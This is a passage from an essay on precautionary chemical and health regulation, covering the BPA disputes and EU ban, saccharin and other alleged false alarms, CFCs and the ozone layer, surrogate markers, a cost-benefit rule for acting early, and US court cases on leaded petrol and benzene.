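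A toxicologist usually gives groups of animals several doses, finds the highest one with no visible harm and divides it by 100, to allow for differences between species and between people. This assumes that the effect never shrinks as the dose rises. A non-monotonic response breaks that assumption because it changes direction. For example, low doses of DES stimulate the pituitary gland to release certain hormones, while high doses suppress them. Cells may also respond to high hormone levels by removing receptors.

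The table gives an invented example. The ordinary curve is d ÷ (d + 1), where d is the dose. The non-monotonic curve multiplies this by 100 ÷ (100 + d) to represent a second process that suppresses the effect at high doses.

| Dose | Effect, ordinary curve | Effect, non-monotonic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 83% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 9% |
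| 10,000 | 100% | 1% |

If a laboratory tested only the two highest doses, in a study too small to detect an effect of 9%, it would see the full effect of the ordinary substance. It would find no effect from the other, divide the highest dose of 10,000 by a safety factor of 100, and declare a dose of 100 safe, although that dose has half of the maximum effect.

### One set of rats, two readings

By the 2000s a few large studies that followed official test guidelines supported the safety of BPA at current exposures, while hundreds of small university studies reported effects at low doses. Guideline studies use standard methods, large groups and strict record-keeping, but they mostly measure familiar outcomes such as organ weights and tumours. University researchers look for subtler changes in behaviour, gene activity or breast tissue, often in small groups of animals and using methods that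 vary between laboratories. Regulators tended to rely on the guideline studies, and the university researchers accused them of ignoring most of the evidence.

American agencies set up the CLARITY-BPA programme to get both kinds of evidence from one experiment. *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* describes how an FDA laboratory ran a two-year guideline study on rats. The staff put measured doses directly into the animals' stomachs and checked cages and bedding for stray BPA. In an earlier 90-day study, untreated rats had about as much BPA residue in their blood as those on the lowest dose. University laboratories received animals or tissue from the same doses and did not know which sample came from which group.

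The two sides still disagreed. According to *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors*, a critique of the EU's approach, neither the 90-day study nor the FDA's two-year one showed consistent low-dose, non-monotonic effects on outcomes sensitive to oestrogen. Rats given ethinyl oestradiol, the oestrogen in many contraceptive pills, showed clear effects in both studies, so the test could detect an oestrogen. In 2020, Jerrold Heindel, a former government scientist who had helped set up the programme, and university researchers who took part in it concluded that BPA did have effects at the lowest dose, 2.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, which was below the 4 micrograms that European regulators then considered safe.

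Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret an effect that appears at 2.5 micrograms but not at 250. The FDA's scientists treated such isolated results as probable chance findings, which is sensible, since a laboratory that compares 20 outcomes at five doses will get about five "significant" differences from a harmless substance. The university scientists replied that requiring effects to increase with dose assumes that non-monotonic effects don't exist. A new experiment could distinguish chance from a real low-dose effect by testing the lowest dose in large groups, on a few outcomes named in advance.

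### A limit 20,000 times lower

In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk, from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram person, the limit fell from 280 micrograms a day to 0.014 micrograms.

EFSA relied on an experiment in which the offspring of mice given BPA had more Th17 cells, a type of white blood cell involved in inflammation. It estimated that the effect would begin to matter in humans at 8.2 nanograms per kilogram a day, divided this by 50 to allow for uncertainty, and rounded the result up to 0.2. Th17 cells play a part in autoimmune disease and lung inflammation, but the mice were not ill, so the increase in cells is a surrogate for disease.

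Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) questioned whether the change was harmful and whether it applied to humans, and proposed its own limit of 200 nanograms. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also dissented formally. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the EMA thought EFSA had been too hasty, given that no animal or human study had demonstrated a causal link.

| Measure | Nanograms of BPA per kilogram of body weight a day |
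|---|---|
| EFSA's limit from 2015 | 4,000 |
| BfR's proposed limit, 2023 | 200 |
| Dietary exposure, from EFSA's 2015 estimate | About 20 to 200 |
| EFSA's limit from 2023 | 0.2 |

EFSA's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* estimates that exposure is two to three orders of magnitude above EFSA's new limit and calls this a health concern for all age groups. Exposure from the same diet is within the German limit. The agencies largely agreed about what people eat but disagreed about whether a change in white blood cells counts as harm.

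### The case for doubt

Sceptics think that most findings of this kind, including the one about Th17 cells, are weak evidence about human health. In the 90-day study, BPA clearly harmed rats, as a weak oestrogen should, but only at doses of 100,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day and above. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* reports that regulators in North America, Australia and Asia put the general population's dietary intake below 0.5 micrograms per kilogram a day, at least 200,000 times less. The human gut and liver also convert most swallowed BPA into an inactive form before it reaches other organs, so experiments that inject it into animals are a poor guide to its effects on people.

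On this view, DES is a misleading precedent. Some women took 125 milligrams a day, roughly 2,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. That is over 4,000 times the dietary intake of BPA, and DES is a much stronger oestrogen. The sceptics add that accepting effects at one dose but not at those above and below it means giving up a useful check against chance, the biological gradient on Hill's list.

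These are good reasons not to treat EFSA's figure as precise, but they are weaker evidence that BPA is safe. The comparison with 100,000 micrograms is reassuring only if the standard tests measure the outcomes that matter, which is part of the dispute. The lack of visible human harm is also uninformative, because a small increase in a common disease would be as hard to detect as the hypothetical breast cancers from DES. How often animal warnings have proved right in general is a separate question.

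### What European law requires

Since 2018 the EU has had legal criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors among pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants). A substance meets them if it acts through the hormone system and that action causes an adverse effect in an organism or its offspring. The causal link only has to be biologically plausible, and animal evidence counts unless there is evidence that the effect is not relevant to humans. The EU will not normally approve a pesticide that meets the criteria unless people's exposure to it is negligible.

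Under this test, regulators can act before people get sick, and the rat experiments of 1939 might well have been enough to catch DES. But regulators need to know both the harm and the mechanism, so an unexplained birth defect doesn't meet the test, and neither does a hormonal change without a recognised harm. In 2023 the EU added a category for suspected endocrine disruptors to its general rules for classifying chemicals, allowing a warning on weaker evidence.

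EU authorities recognised BPA as an endocrine disruptor in 2017. In December 2024, after a new EFSA opinion, the European Commission adopted a ban on it in materials that touch food. Food Packaging Forum's *EU BPA ban reaches main transition deadline* explains the timetable, which the Commission corrected and clarified in February 2026.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2026 | Manufacturers can no longer put most new food packaging and utensils made with BPA on the market |
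| 20 July 2027 | Companies must stop filling leftover single-use packaging, and sellers must withdraw reusable items |
| 20 January 2028 | The first rule extends to packaging for certain preserved fruit, vegetables and fish, to metal packaging with BPA only on the outside, and to professional food equipment |
| 20 January 2029 | Companies must stop filling leftover packaging of these types, and sellers must withdraw the professional equipment |

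Shops may sell food in the old packaging until stocks run out. Resin linings for containers of more than 1,000 litres and certain filter membranes remain legal, provided that no BPA is detectable in the food. The Commission gave more time where it considered replacement technically harder, which reduces the cost if the alarm about BPA proves false.

### Replacing one bisphenol with another

Regrettable substitution means replacing a restricted chemical with a close relative that turns out to be similarly harmful. Bisphenol S has nearly the same structure as BPA and also acts on oestrogen receptors. When the EU restricted BPA in the heat-sensitive paper used for till receipts from January 2020, many paper makers switched to bisphenol S. Plastic sold as "BPA-free" can also contain it.

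A rule that demands separate evidence on each substance encourages manufacturers to replace a well-studied chemical with a similar one that has been studied less. Bisphenol A (BPA) had accumulated decades of studies, many of them unfavourable, while bisphenol S had few, so a manufacturer could truthfully describe bisphenol S as having no proven harm.

The new EU rules reduce the problem by covering bisphenols that regulators have classified as hazardous. According to Ingredients Network's *Bisphenol A packaging ban brings challenges*, the ban already covers bisphenol S and is due to extend to bisphenols F and AF. Regulators must still make a finding about each chemical before adding it, so a manufacturer can avoid the ban by switching to one that few people have studied. Banning the whole family would prevent this but might also remove some harmless chemicals.

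### The American position

FDA's *Bisphenol A (BPA)* (2010, last updated November 2014) states that BPA is safe at the levels currently found in food. The agency withdrew approval for BPA plastic in baby bottles in 2012 and for BPA coatings in infant formula packaging in 2013, but on the ground that manufacturers had already abandoned these uses. The Environmental Defense Fund and other groups petitioned for tighter limits in 2022. In May 2026 the petition was under review, and the FDA still listed BPA under "Scientific Assessment".

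The EPA, which regulates chemicals outside food and medicine, had ordered companies to hand over unpublished health studies on 16 chemicals by March 2025. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Delays Industry Deadline to Submit for Data on 16 Chemicals* (2026) notes that BPA is one of them. After several delays, the deadline is now 21 May 2027. EPA's *Reporting Deadline Extension for the Health and Safety Data Reporting Rule* (2026) explains that the agency may narrow the rule and wants to spare companies duplicate work. Critics warned that some studies could be lost in the meantime, since companies routinely discard old records. The agency replied that record-keeping rules still apply.

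In 1996 the US Congress told the EPA to test all pesticides for oestrogen-like effects, starting by August 1999. The agency set up two tiers of tests. The first has 11 laboratory tests, some on live animals and some on cells, that show whether a chemical interacts with the oestrogen, androgen or thyroid systems. The second measures what harm the chemical does and at what dose.

By 2021 the EPA had published first-tier results for 52 chemicals, recommended further tests for 18 of them and ordered no second-tier tests. It had listed another 109 chemicals but ordered no tests on them. Some staff told the Inspector General's investigators that they had been instructed to work as if the programme had lost its budget. The agency's list of chemicals to consider included about 1,300 pesticides, which would take more than five centuries to screen at the rate of 52 in 23 years.

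Between 1999 and 2009, the EPA regulated 79 pesticides on the basis of endocrine effects through ordinary pesticide reviews, outside its endocrine screening programme. But *Failure to Launch*, a history of that programme, found no pesticide that the EPA had regulated as an endocrine disruptor. The EPA (2025) attributes the programme's delay to a lack of fast, cheap tests, weak support from agency leaders and repeated White House proposals to end the funding.

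In October 2023 the EPA announced a plan to rebuild its endocrine disruptor screening programme, starting with the pesticides most likely to affect human hormones. In autumn 2024 it demanded data from the makers of 24 high-priority pesticides, and that December it settled a lawsuit over the delay. The EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* covers more than 200 others, and by 31 March 2026 the agency had demanded data on one of them.

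## How often early signals have proved right

Asbestos, tobacco and leaded petrol are famous because the warnings about them proved right. Historians rarely write about warnings that proved wrong, so these cases cannot show how often early warnings are right.

The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection contains fourteen histories, all of missed warnings. The agency asked industry representatives for false alarms to set beside them. Some people recommended an American publication with about 25 examples, and the agency offered to print the strongest half dozen, but after a closer look they did not take up the offer. That left a few loose suggestions, such as the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the "millennium bug" in computers. The agency favoured precaution and had not searched systematically, so its failure to find a good case is weak evidence that false alarms are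 rare.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner describe a more thorough search in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's 2013 volume. They collected 88 cases that someone had called unnecessary regulation, most of them from a few books and reports critical of regulators. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. They judged the evidence from reviews by international panels, or from national reviews if there were none, and used journal articles only where neither existed.

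| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

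Besides saccharin, the false alarms were food irradiation, swine flu and a maize disease. The United States withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no further uses until the 1980s, by which time a World Health Organization review had found the process safe. In 1976 President Ford ordered vaccination of the whole country against a flu that never spread. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture expected a fungus to ruin the maize crop again and had farmers plant extra, but the fungus did far less damage than the year before. The flu and maize alarms were forecasts of natural events, so only saccharin and food irradiation were false alarms about a technology.

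The four false alarms are less than 5% of the 88 cases, but that is a poor estimate of how often warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner considered only 32 cases settled as either real or false. Four out of 32 is one in eight. If all 32 unsettled cases also turned out to be false, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. All these figures cover only cases that critics had picked out. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but they did not count the missed warnings.

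Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to how the original journal article had sorted its cases. Cox argued that it called many highly uncertain risks "real", for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as causes. Some entries in the list support this complaint. For example, it counts as real the risk that homocysteine, a substance in the blood, causes hardening of the arteries. In two large trials in 2006, lowering patients' homocysteine with B vitamins did not prevent heart attacks. But the list also understates some risks. It treats the link between mad cow disease and its human form as unsettled, although scientists widely accept that people caught the human form from infected beef. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

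Cases also change category over time. In 2024 a review for the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer, which makes this example of an unsettled risk look more like a false alarm.

The 11 cases in which no government acted don't count as mistaken regulation, but most of them are evidence about how often warnings are wrong. The MMR scare began in 1998 with a study of 12 children. Large studies found no link to autism, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010, but by then many British parents had refused the vaccine. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, is another of the 11. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 while facing many lawsuits over birth defects. Later studies cleared it, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Hill had assumed that doctors who lost such a drug could prescribe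 something else, but American doctors had no approved drug for the condition for thirty years.

### Saccharin

On 9 March 1977 the FDA announced that a Canadian study had confirmed that saccharin caused cancer in rats. According to the law review article *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*, the agency concluded that it therefore had to ban saccharin from food. The Delaney Clause did not allow it to consider the dose, which Time's *Saccharin seems pretty safe* put at the equivalent of 800 glasses of diet soda a day for life.

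Laboratories use high doses, such as the 800 glasses that critics made fun of, because an experiment on a few hundred rats will almost certainly miss a cancer that a normal dose causes in one animal in 10,000. Estimating the risk at normal doses from high-dose results is difficult. *Sack Saccharin*, an article in the activist magazine Science for the People, assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose and predicted 1,200 American cancer cases a year from consumption at the time.

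Consumers who faced losing their diet drinks protested the FDA's proposed ban on saccharin. In November 1977, Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act*, which blocked the ban for 18 months and required a warning label instead. Congress kept renewing the delay, and the FDA dropped its proposal in 1991.

Researchers meanwhile worked out how the rats got their tumours. The National Toxicology Program's *Report on Carcinogens, Eleventh Edition*, lists conditions that must occur together or in sequence. The rats' urine must have a pH above 6.5, more sodium and a larger volume than usual, and crystals or other solid particles. The particles damage the bladder lining, which grows back faster than normal, and tumours develop in the growing tissue. Male rats are especially prone to this, perhaps because their urine contains a lot of protein. Human urine is different enough that the program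 did not expect the same process in people.

The US National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of likely human carcinogens in 2000. EFSA's *Re-evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts (E 954)* raised the acceptable daily intake in 2024 from 5 to 9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, because the old limit had relied on tumours in rats.

Studies of people alone could not have settled the matter. Americans had roughly 30,000 new bladder cancers a year in the late 1970s, so 1,200 more would have meant a relative risk of about 1.04. The National Toxicology Program concedes that nobody can prove or disprove a risk that weak, and that a small extra risk among heavy users remains possible. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* notes that a panel of the program's scientific advisers voted 4–3 in 1997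 to keep saccharin on the list. The case for a false alarm therefore rests mainly on the mechanism, and it is strong but falls slightly short of proof.

The mistake about saccharin did little harm because the ban never took effect. In the Los Angeles Times article *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*, Kenneth Olden, who headed the institute responsible for the list, defends the original listing as "a prudent, protective step". Aspartame arrived in 1981 and quickly took over the market. Hansen and Tickner suggest that saccharin had discouraged companies from developing rival sweeteners.

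The United States banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969 after tumours appeared in rats. FDA scientists concluded in 1984 that the evidence did not show it to be a carcinogen, and Europeans still use it, but the American ban remains in place after 57 years. By comparison, it took 23 years to remove the warning from saccharin, a sweetener that stayed on sale.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in aerosol cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with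 another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in the late 1970s, before anyone had measured any ozone loss from them, so the ban was based only on theory. It did not cover refrigerators or air conditioning.

The threat to the ozone layer then seemed to shrink. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. As chemists measured the reactions better, the estimate dropped to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and between 2% and 4% in 1984, so a regulator who followed the best available science would have had less reason to worry after each revision.

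In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. The loss came from reactions that the models had omitted, which take place on icy clouds that form only in extreme cold. Molina and Rowland had been right that CFCs would destroy ozone, but no one had predicted where the damage would first appear or how fast it would develop.

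In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. Percival (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?*, calls it the leading example of strict regulation adopted while a risk was still "entirely theoretical". That is slightly too strong, because governments knew about the ozone hole. But scientists did not announce the results of the research flights that tied the hole to chlorine until two weeks after the signing, and nobody had traced any skin cancers to CFCs.

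Several things made agreement on CFCs easier than it would have been on asbestos. A small number of chemical companies made almost all the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Aerosol makers could switch to cheaper hydrocarbon gases. The companies that made CFCs for refrigerators were also the most likely to invent and sell replacements, so a worldwide limit could help them. In 1975 DuPont had promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs harmed health through the ozone layer, much as Kehoe had promised for leaded petrol. In March 1988, after an expert panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

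Even this early action came too late to prevent decades of harm. The main CFCs last between about 50 and 100 years in the air, and scientists do not expect ozone over the Antarctic to return to its 1980 level until about 2066. Some of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

### When a surrogate can replace an outcome

Governments acted on ozone loss as a surrogate for skin cancer, much as they had acted on blood lead as a surrogate for lost intelligence. Medicine has tested surrogates far more often than environmental regulation has, because a drug company can run a trial of both the marker and the disease. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for replacing the outcome with the marker. In plain words, they are:

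1. The treatment changes the marker.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The marker predicts the outcome.
4. Once a patient's marker reading is known, knowing whether the patient had the treatment adds nothing to the prediction.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. It requires that the whole effect of the treatment (or, for a hazard, the exposure) on the outcome pass through the marker.

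The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that drugs can suppress a warning sign and still kill patients through another effect. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the mid-1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppress these beats, and many doctors reasoned that this would prevent deaths. Some thought it unethical to give such patients a placebo.

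CAST randomly assigned 1,498 patients to one of the drugs or a placebo, after checking that the drug suppressed each patient's extra heartbeats. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.4. The extra beats did predict death, so the third condition held. The fourth failed because the drugs could set off a fatal rhythm in a damaged heart.

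Regulators still rely on surrogates because the alternative is to wait. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, provided that the company later runs a trial to confirm the benefit. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 cancer drug uses that the FDA had approved in this way between 2013 and 2017. Later trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The agency had converted 29 to full approval, some based on another surrogate. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved after a median of more than six years.

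The other 26 drugs did not necessarily fail, since some trials were unfinished and others did not measure survival well. Still, fewer than half of these drugs, all approved on the basis of a marker, had a proven benefit. HIV drugs did much better, because the amount of virus in a patient's blood closely predicted illness and death. Makena, a synthetic hormone, did worse. The FDA approved it in 2011 to prevent premature birth, the same purpose for which doctors had once prescribed DES. A trial in about 1,700 women found no benefit, and the FDA withdrew approval in 2023.

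Checking whether a marker meets Prentice's conditions requires data on the outcome, so nobody can validate a marker for a new, slow-acting hazard until the harm has appeared. Until then, a regulator has to rely on evidence from an older hazard that works in a similar way. The same is true of a test score used as a proxy for later harm from an AI model.

### Cancer classifications without human cases

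The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, sorts substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Group 1 substances cause cancer in humans, Group 2A substances probably do, Group 2B substances possibly do, and Group 3 substances can't be classified on the evidence available. Since the early 1990s, IARC's expert panels have sometimes moved a substance up or down because of how it acts in the body, without waiting for conclusive evidence from human cases.

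| Substance | Decision based largely on mechanism | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas | Up to Group 1 in 1994 | A study of 18,000 exposed American workers found some excess cancers at high exposure, but IARC still rated the human evidence as limited |
| TCDD, the most toxic dioxin | Up to Group 1 in 1997 | In 2009 IARC judged the human evidence sufficient by itself |
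| Saccharin | Down from Group 2B to Group 3 in 1999 | No later reversal |
| Melamine, used in plastics | Kept in Group 3 in 1999 | Up to Group 2B in 2017 |
| PFOA, a "forever chemical" | Up to Group 1 in 2023 | Too early to tell |

The upward moves have held, though only the one for dioxin has had a clear test. Melamine shows that reassurance based on a mechanism can fail. It caused bladder tumours in rats at doses that also gave them bladder stones. The 1999 panel treated the tumours as a consequence of the stones, much as saccharin's tumours seemed to depend on crystals in the urine. In 2008, infant formula contaminated with melamine gave many thousands of Chinese babies urinary stones, which showed that people could get them too.

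All these substances had already attracted suspicion. When an ordinary chemical fails an animal test, the signal is less likely to prove right. The biochemist Bruce Ames and his colleague Lois Gold found that about half of both the natural and the synthetic chemicals tested at high doses caused tumours in rats or mice.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 chemicals cause cancer at the doses people receive. The animal test catches 90 of these 100 but also flags 450 of the 900 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 540 positive results, or one in six, are correct. These numbers are invented, apart from the overall share of positives, but they show that a test can catch nearly every real hazard even when most of its positive results are false.

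A regulator might reasonably act on such a test, even though doing so would mean restricting five harmless chemicals for every dangerous one. One in six is about 17%, well above the 10% that Page's rule required when a missed warning was nine times as bad as a false alarm.

### The risks that precaution creates

Restricting five harmless products to catch one dangerous one can itself do harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle, which forbids an activity until someone shows it to be safe, gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including regulating and doing nothing, so a rule against taking risks forbids them all. Sunstein says people think the principle gives an answer because they look at one risk and overlook the others, feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and trust nature more than they should.

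In the 1970s scientists found that the nitrites in bacon can form carcinogens in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal food poisoning, and no single substitute did everything they did, so a ban would have replaced one risk with another. The US Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C that blocks the carcinogens. Within about twenty years, the nitrite residue in cured meat had fallen to a fifth of its former level.

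After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear plants. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost power, and that the added pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Any judgment of the decision has to weigh those deaths, even if the true number is half the estimate, against the chance of a serious accident at a German reactor.

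In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer by trying things, correcting their mistakes, and growing rich enough to cope with the mistakes that remain. He objected to rules that permit no trial without a guarantee against error, because they also prevent learning. Trial and error works best when errors show up quickly. When harm takes thirty years to appear, society repeats the error many times before correcting it, as it did with asbestos.

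Percival replies that critics of the precautionary principle are attacking a straw man, because the Rio Declaration does not say how cautious to be. Sunstein accepts the declaration's weaker version of the principle. Percival also doubts that substitutes will usually be worse. People mostly learn about risks from the harm they do, so a product that has raised serious concern in advance is unlikely to be safer on average than whatever replaces it. Regulation can also have unplanned benefits. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, for example, reduced accidental deaths and suicides.

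Sachs, a law professor who defends even the strong version, reads it as a rule about who must do the research. A company would have to study its product's risks and justify them before any harm occurs, but would not have to eliminate them.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Sunstein agrees that spending to prevent a small chance of disaster makes sense, and Percival agrees that the principle is not a rule for making decisions. Sunstein's point about substitutes seems right whenever someone can name the other risk, as with nitrites or German coal. It is much weaker when nobody has identified the other risk, because an opponent can raise the possibility of an unknown risk against any measure.

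### A rule for acting early

A simple rule can take in most of this. Acting early pays when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the warning is true, H is the harm avoided by not waiting, and C is the cost of acting. H excludes any harm that a later measure would still prevent. This is Page's comparison of the two errors in another form. A missed warning loses H − C, a false alarm loses C, and p(H − C) > (1 − p)C simplifies to pH > C.

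In the steady case, 100,000 people a year are exposed to a hazard and 1% of them die from it thirty years later. The regulator can act now or wait ten years for a better study. If the warning is true, waiting will lead to 10,000 deaths. At £2 million per death, close to the figure British officials use, H is £20 billion. If replacing the product costs £150 million a year, C is £1.5 billion. Acting now has the lower expected cost if p, the probability that the warning is true, is above 7.5%.

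But the people would die thirty years after the money was spent, and economists usually give future losses less weight. The table shows how high p must be at different discount rates.

| Discount rate a year | Present value of one death in thirty years | Probability needed to justify acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £2.00 million | 7.5% |
| 1.5% (the British Treasury's rate for health) | £1.28 million | 11.7% |
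| 3% | £0.82 million | 18.2% |
| 5% | £0.46 million | 32.4% |

A warning with a 10% chance of being true justifies action only in the first row. If the deaths came after one year instead of thirty, even a 5% discount rate would raise the threshold only to 7.9%. Latency therefore weakens the case for early action in this calculation, although it is also why waiting does so much damage. The first row is the right one for someone who thinks a death in 2056 matters as much as one today.

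Substitutes raise the threshold too. If the replacement has a 5% chance of being just as deadly, p must be at least 12.5% with no discounting.

The rule also leaves out option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open when a regulator may soon know more. Suppose that a study will settle the question in two years, and that a ban means scrapping factories worth £1 billion, which cannot be recovered if the warning proves false. Banning now costs £1.3 billion, including £0.3 billion for two years of the more expensive replacement. Waiting costs nothing if the warning is false. If it is true, waiting costs £5 billion, made up of £1 billion for the factories and £4 billion for 2,000 deaths. Banning now is better only if p is above 26%, compared with 7.5% when there are no factories to lose.

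The value of keeping options open can also favour early action. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so no later government could undo a year's emissions. Waiting also lets an industry build more factories, which makes a later ban more expensive.

A partial measure can leave a government free to go further or stop. The American aerosol ban ended the least essential use of CFCs and left the costly decision about refrigerators for later. In 1976 a member of the government's vaccine advisory committee suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Officials feared that distribution would then take too long, a fair concern because the 1957 flu had arrived before most people could get a vaccine. They vaccinated 40 million people instead. The epidemic never came, and one in every 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated developed a rare nerve disease, compared with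 fewer than one in a million of the unvaccinated.

Some decisions don't depend on these refinements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1987 that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the treaty was worth signing even if the ozone-depletion theory had only a 0.6% chance of being right. This compares the treaty with having no treaty, rather than with signing one later.

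The rule totals costs and benefits in pounds without accounting for who bears or receives them. Producers and customers pay now, while the people who would otherwise die may be children or not yet born. The rule also treats a one in a hundred chance of killing a million people as equal to the certainty of killing 10,000. Many people would reject this, because a society may not recover from losing a million people.

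Above all, someone has to estimate p. A producer gains from a low estimate and often holds most of the data, as the lead industry did for forty years. Sachs's version of precaution would change that incentive by requiring companies to study a product's risks before selling it, which would give them a reason to find out early.

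## How much proof regulators and courts have demanded

In practice, regulators restrict a product by applying a legal test, not by multiplying p by H. A legislature writes the test into a statute, an agency decides that its evidence meets the test, and the producers usually challenge that decision in court. Over fifty years of these disputes, the amount of proof considered sufficient has varied widely, even among judges on the same case.

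### Leaded petrol and the word "endanger"

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the EPA to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the agency used this power to make refiners cut the lead in their petrol over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. It had found that lead from exhausts presented "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children. It conceded that nobody could say exactly how much airborne lead was dangerous, because people also absorbed lead from food and old paint.

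The Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and other companies asked the federal appeals court in Washington to set the rules aside. They argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, and that lead from petrol had to be harmful by itself, without counting lead from other sources. Two of the three judges agreed, and published their reasons in January 1975. Judge Malcolm Wilkey thought that the only convincing proof of future harm was past harm, from which an agency could infer that the same causes would have the same effect again.

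A judge who requires proof of past harm will always accept a warning about a slow poison only after it has harmed people. The requirement still has some merit, because the agency was about to impose large costs on an industry and its studies conflicted. A comparison of seven cities, for example, had found no consistent relation between lead in the air and lead in residents' blood.

The full D.C. Circuit reheard *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* and reversed the earlier decision in March 1976, by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had been outvoted the first time, began with the ordinary meaning of "endanger". A hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a law against danger allows the government to act before any damage occurs. Wright also rejected the argument that lead from petrol had to be judged by itself, because lead from every source mixes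 in the blood and an agency that had to judge each source alone might never find one to blame.

Wright wrote that the probability of harm required depends on how severe the harm would be, a standard close to Page's rule. A small risk of a grave injury and a large risk of a slight one can both count as danger. Where the science was unsettled, the court would "not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". The agency still needed a rational basis in the evidence, but the judges asked only whether its conclusion was reasonable, not whether they would have reached it themselves.

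The statute also required the EPA to find, before prohibiting an additive, that the likely replacement would be less dangerous.

Later events favoured the majority. Some of the best evidence that lead from petrol was reaching people's blood came from the fall in lead levels in both during the late 1970s. Much of the proof the dissenters wanted therefore appeared only once refiners were using less lead. In 1977 Congress widened the law's wording to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. The EPA applied that test to lead from aircraft in 2023.

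### Benzene and "significant risk"

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. Most of the evidence came from workers who had breathed far higher concentrations than 10 parts per million. The agency reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

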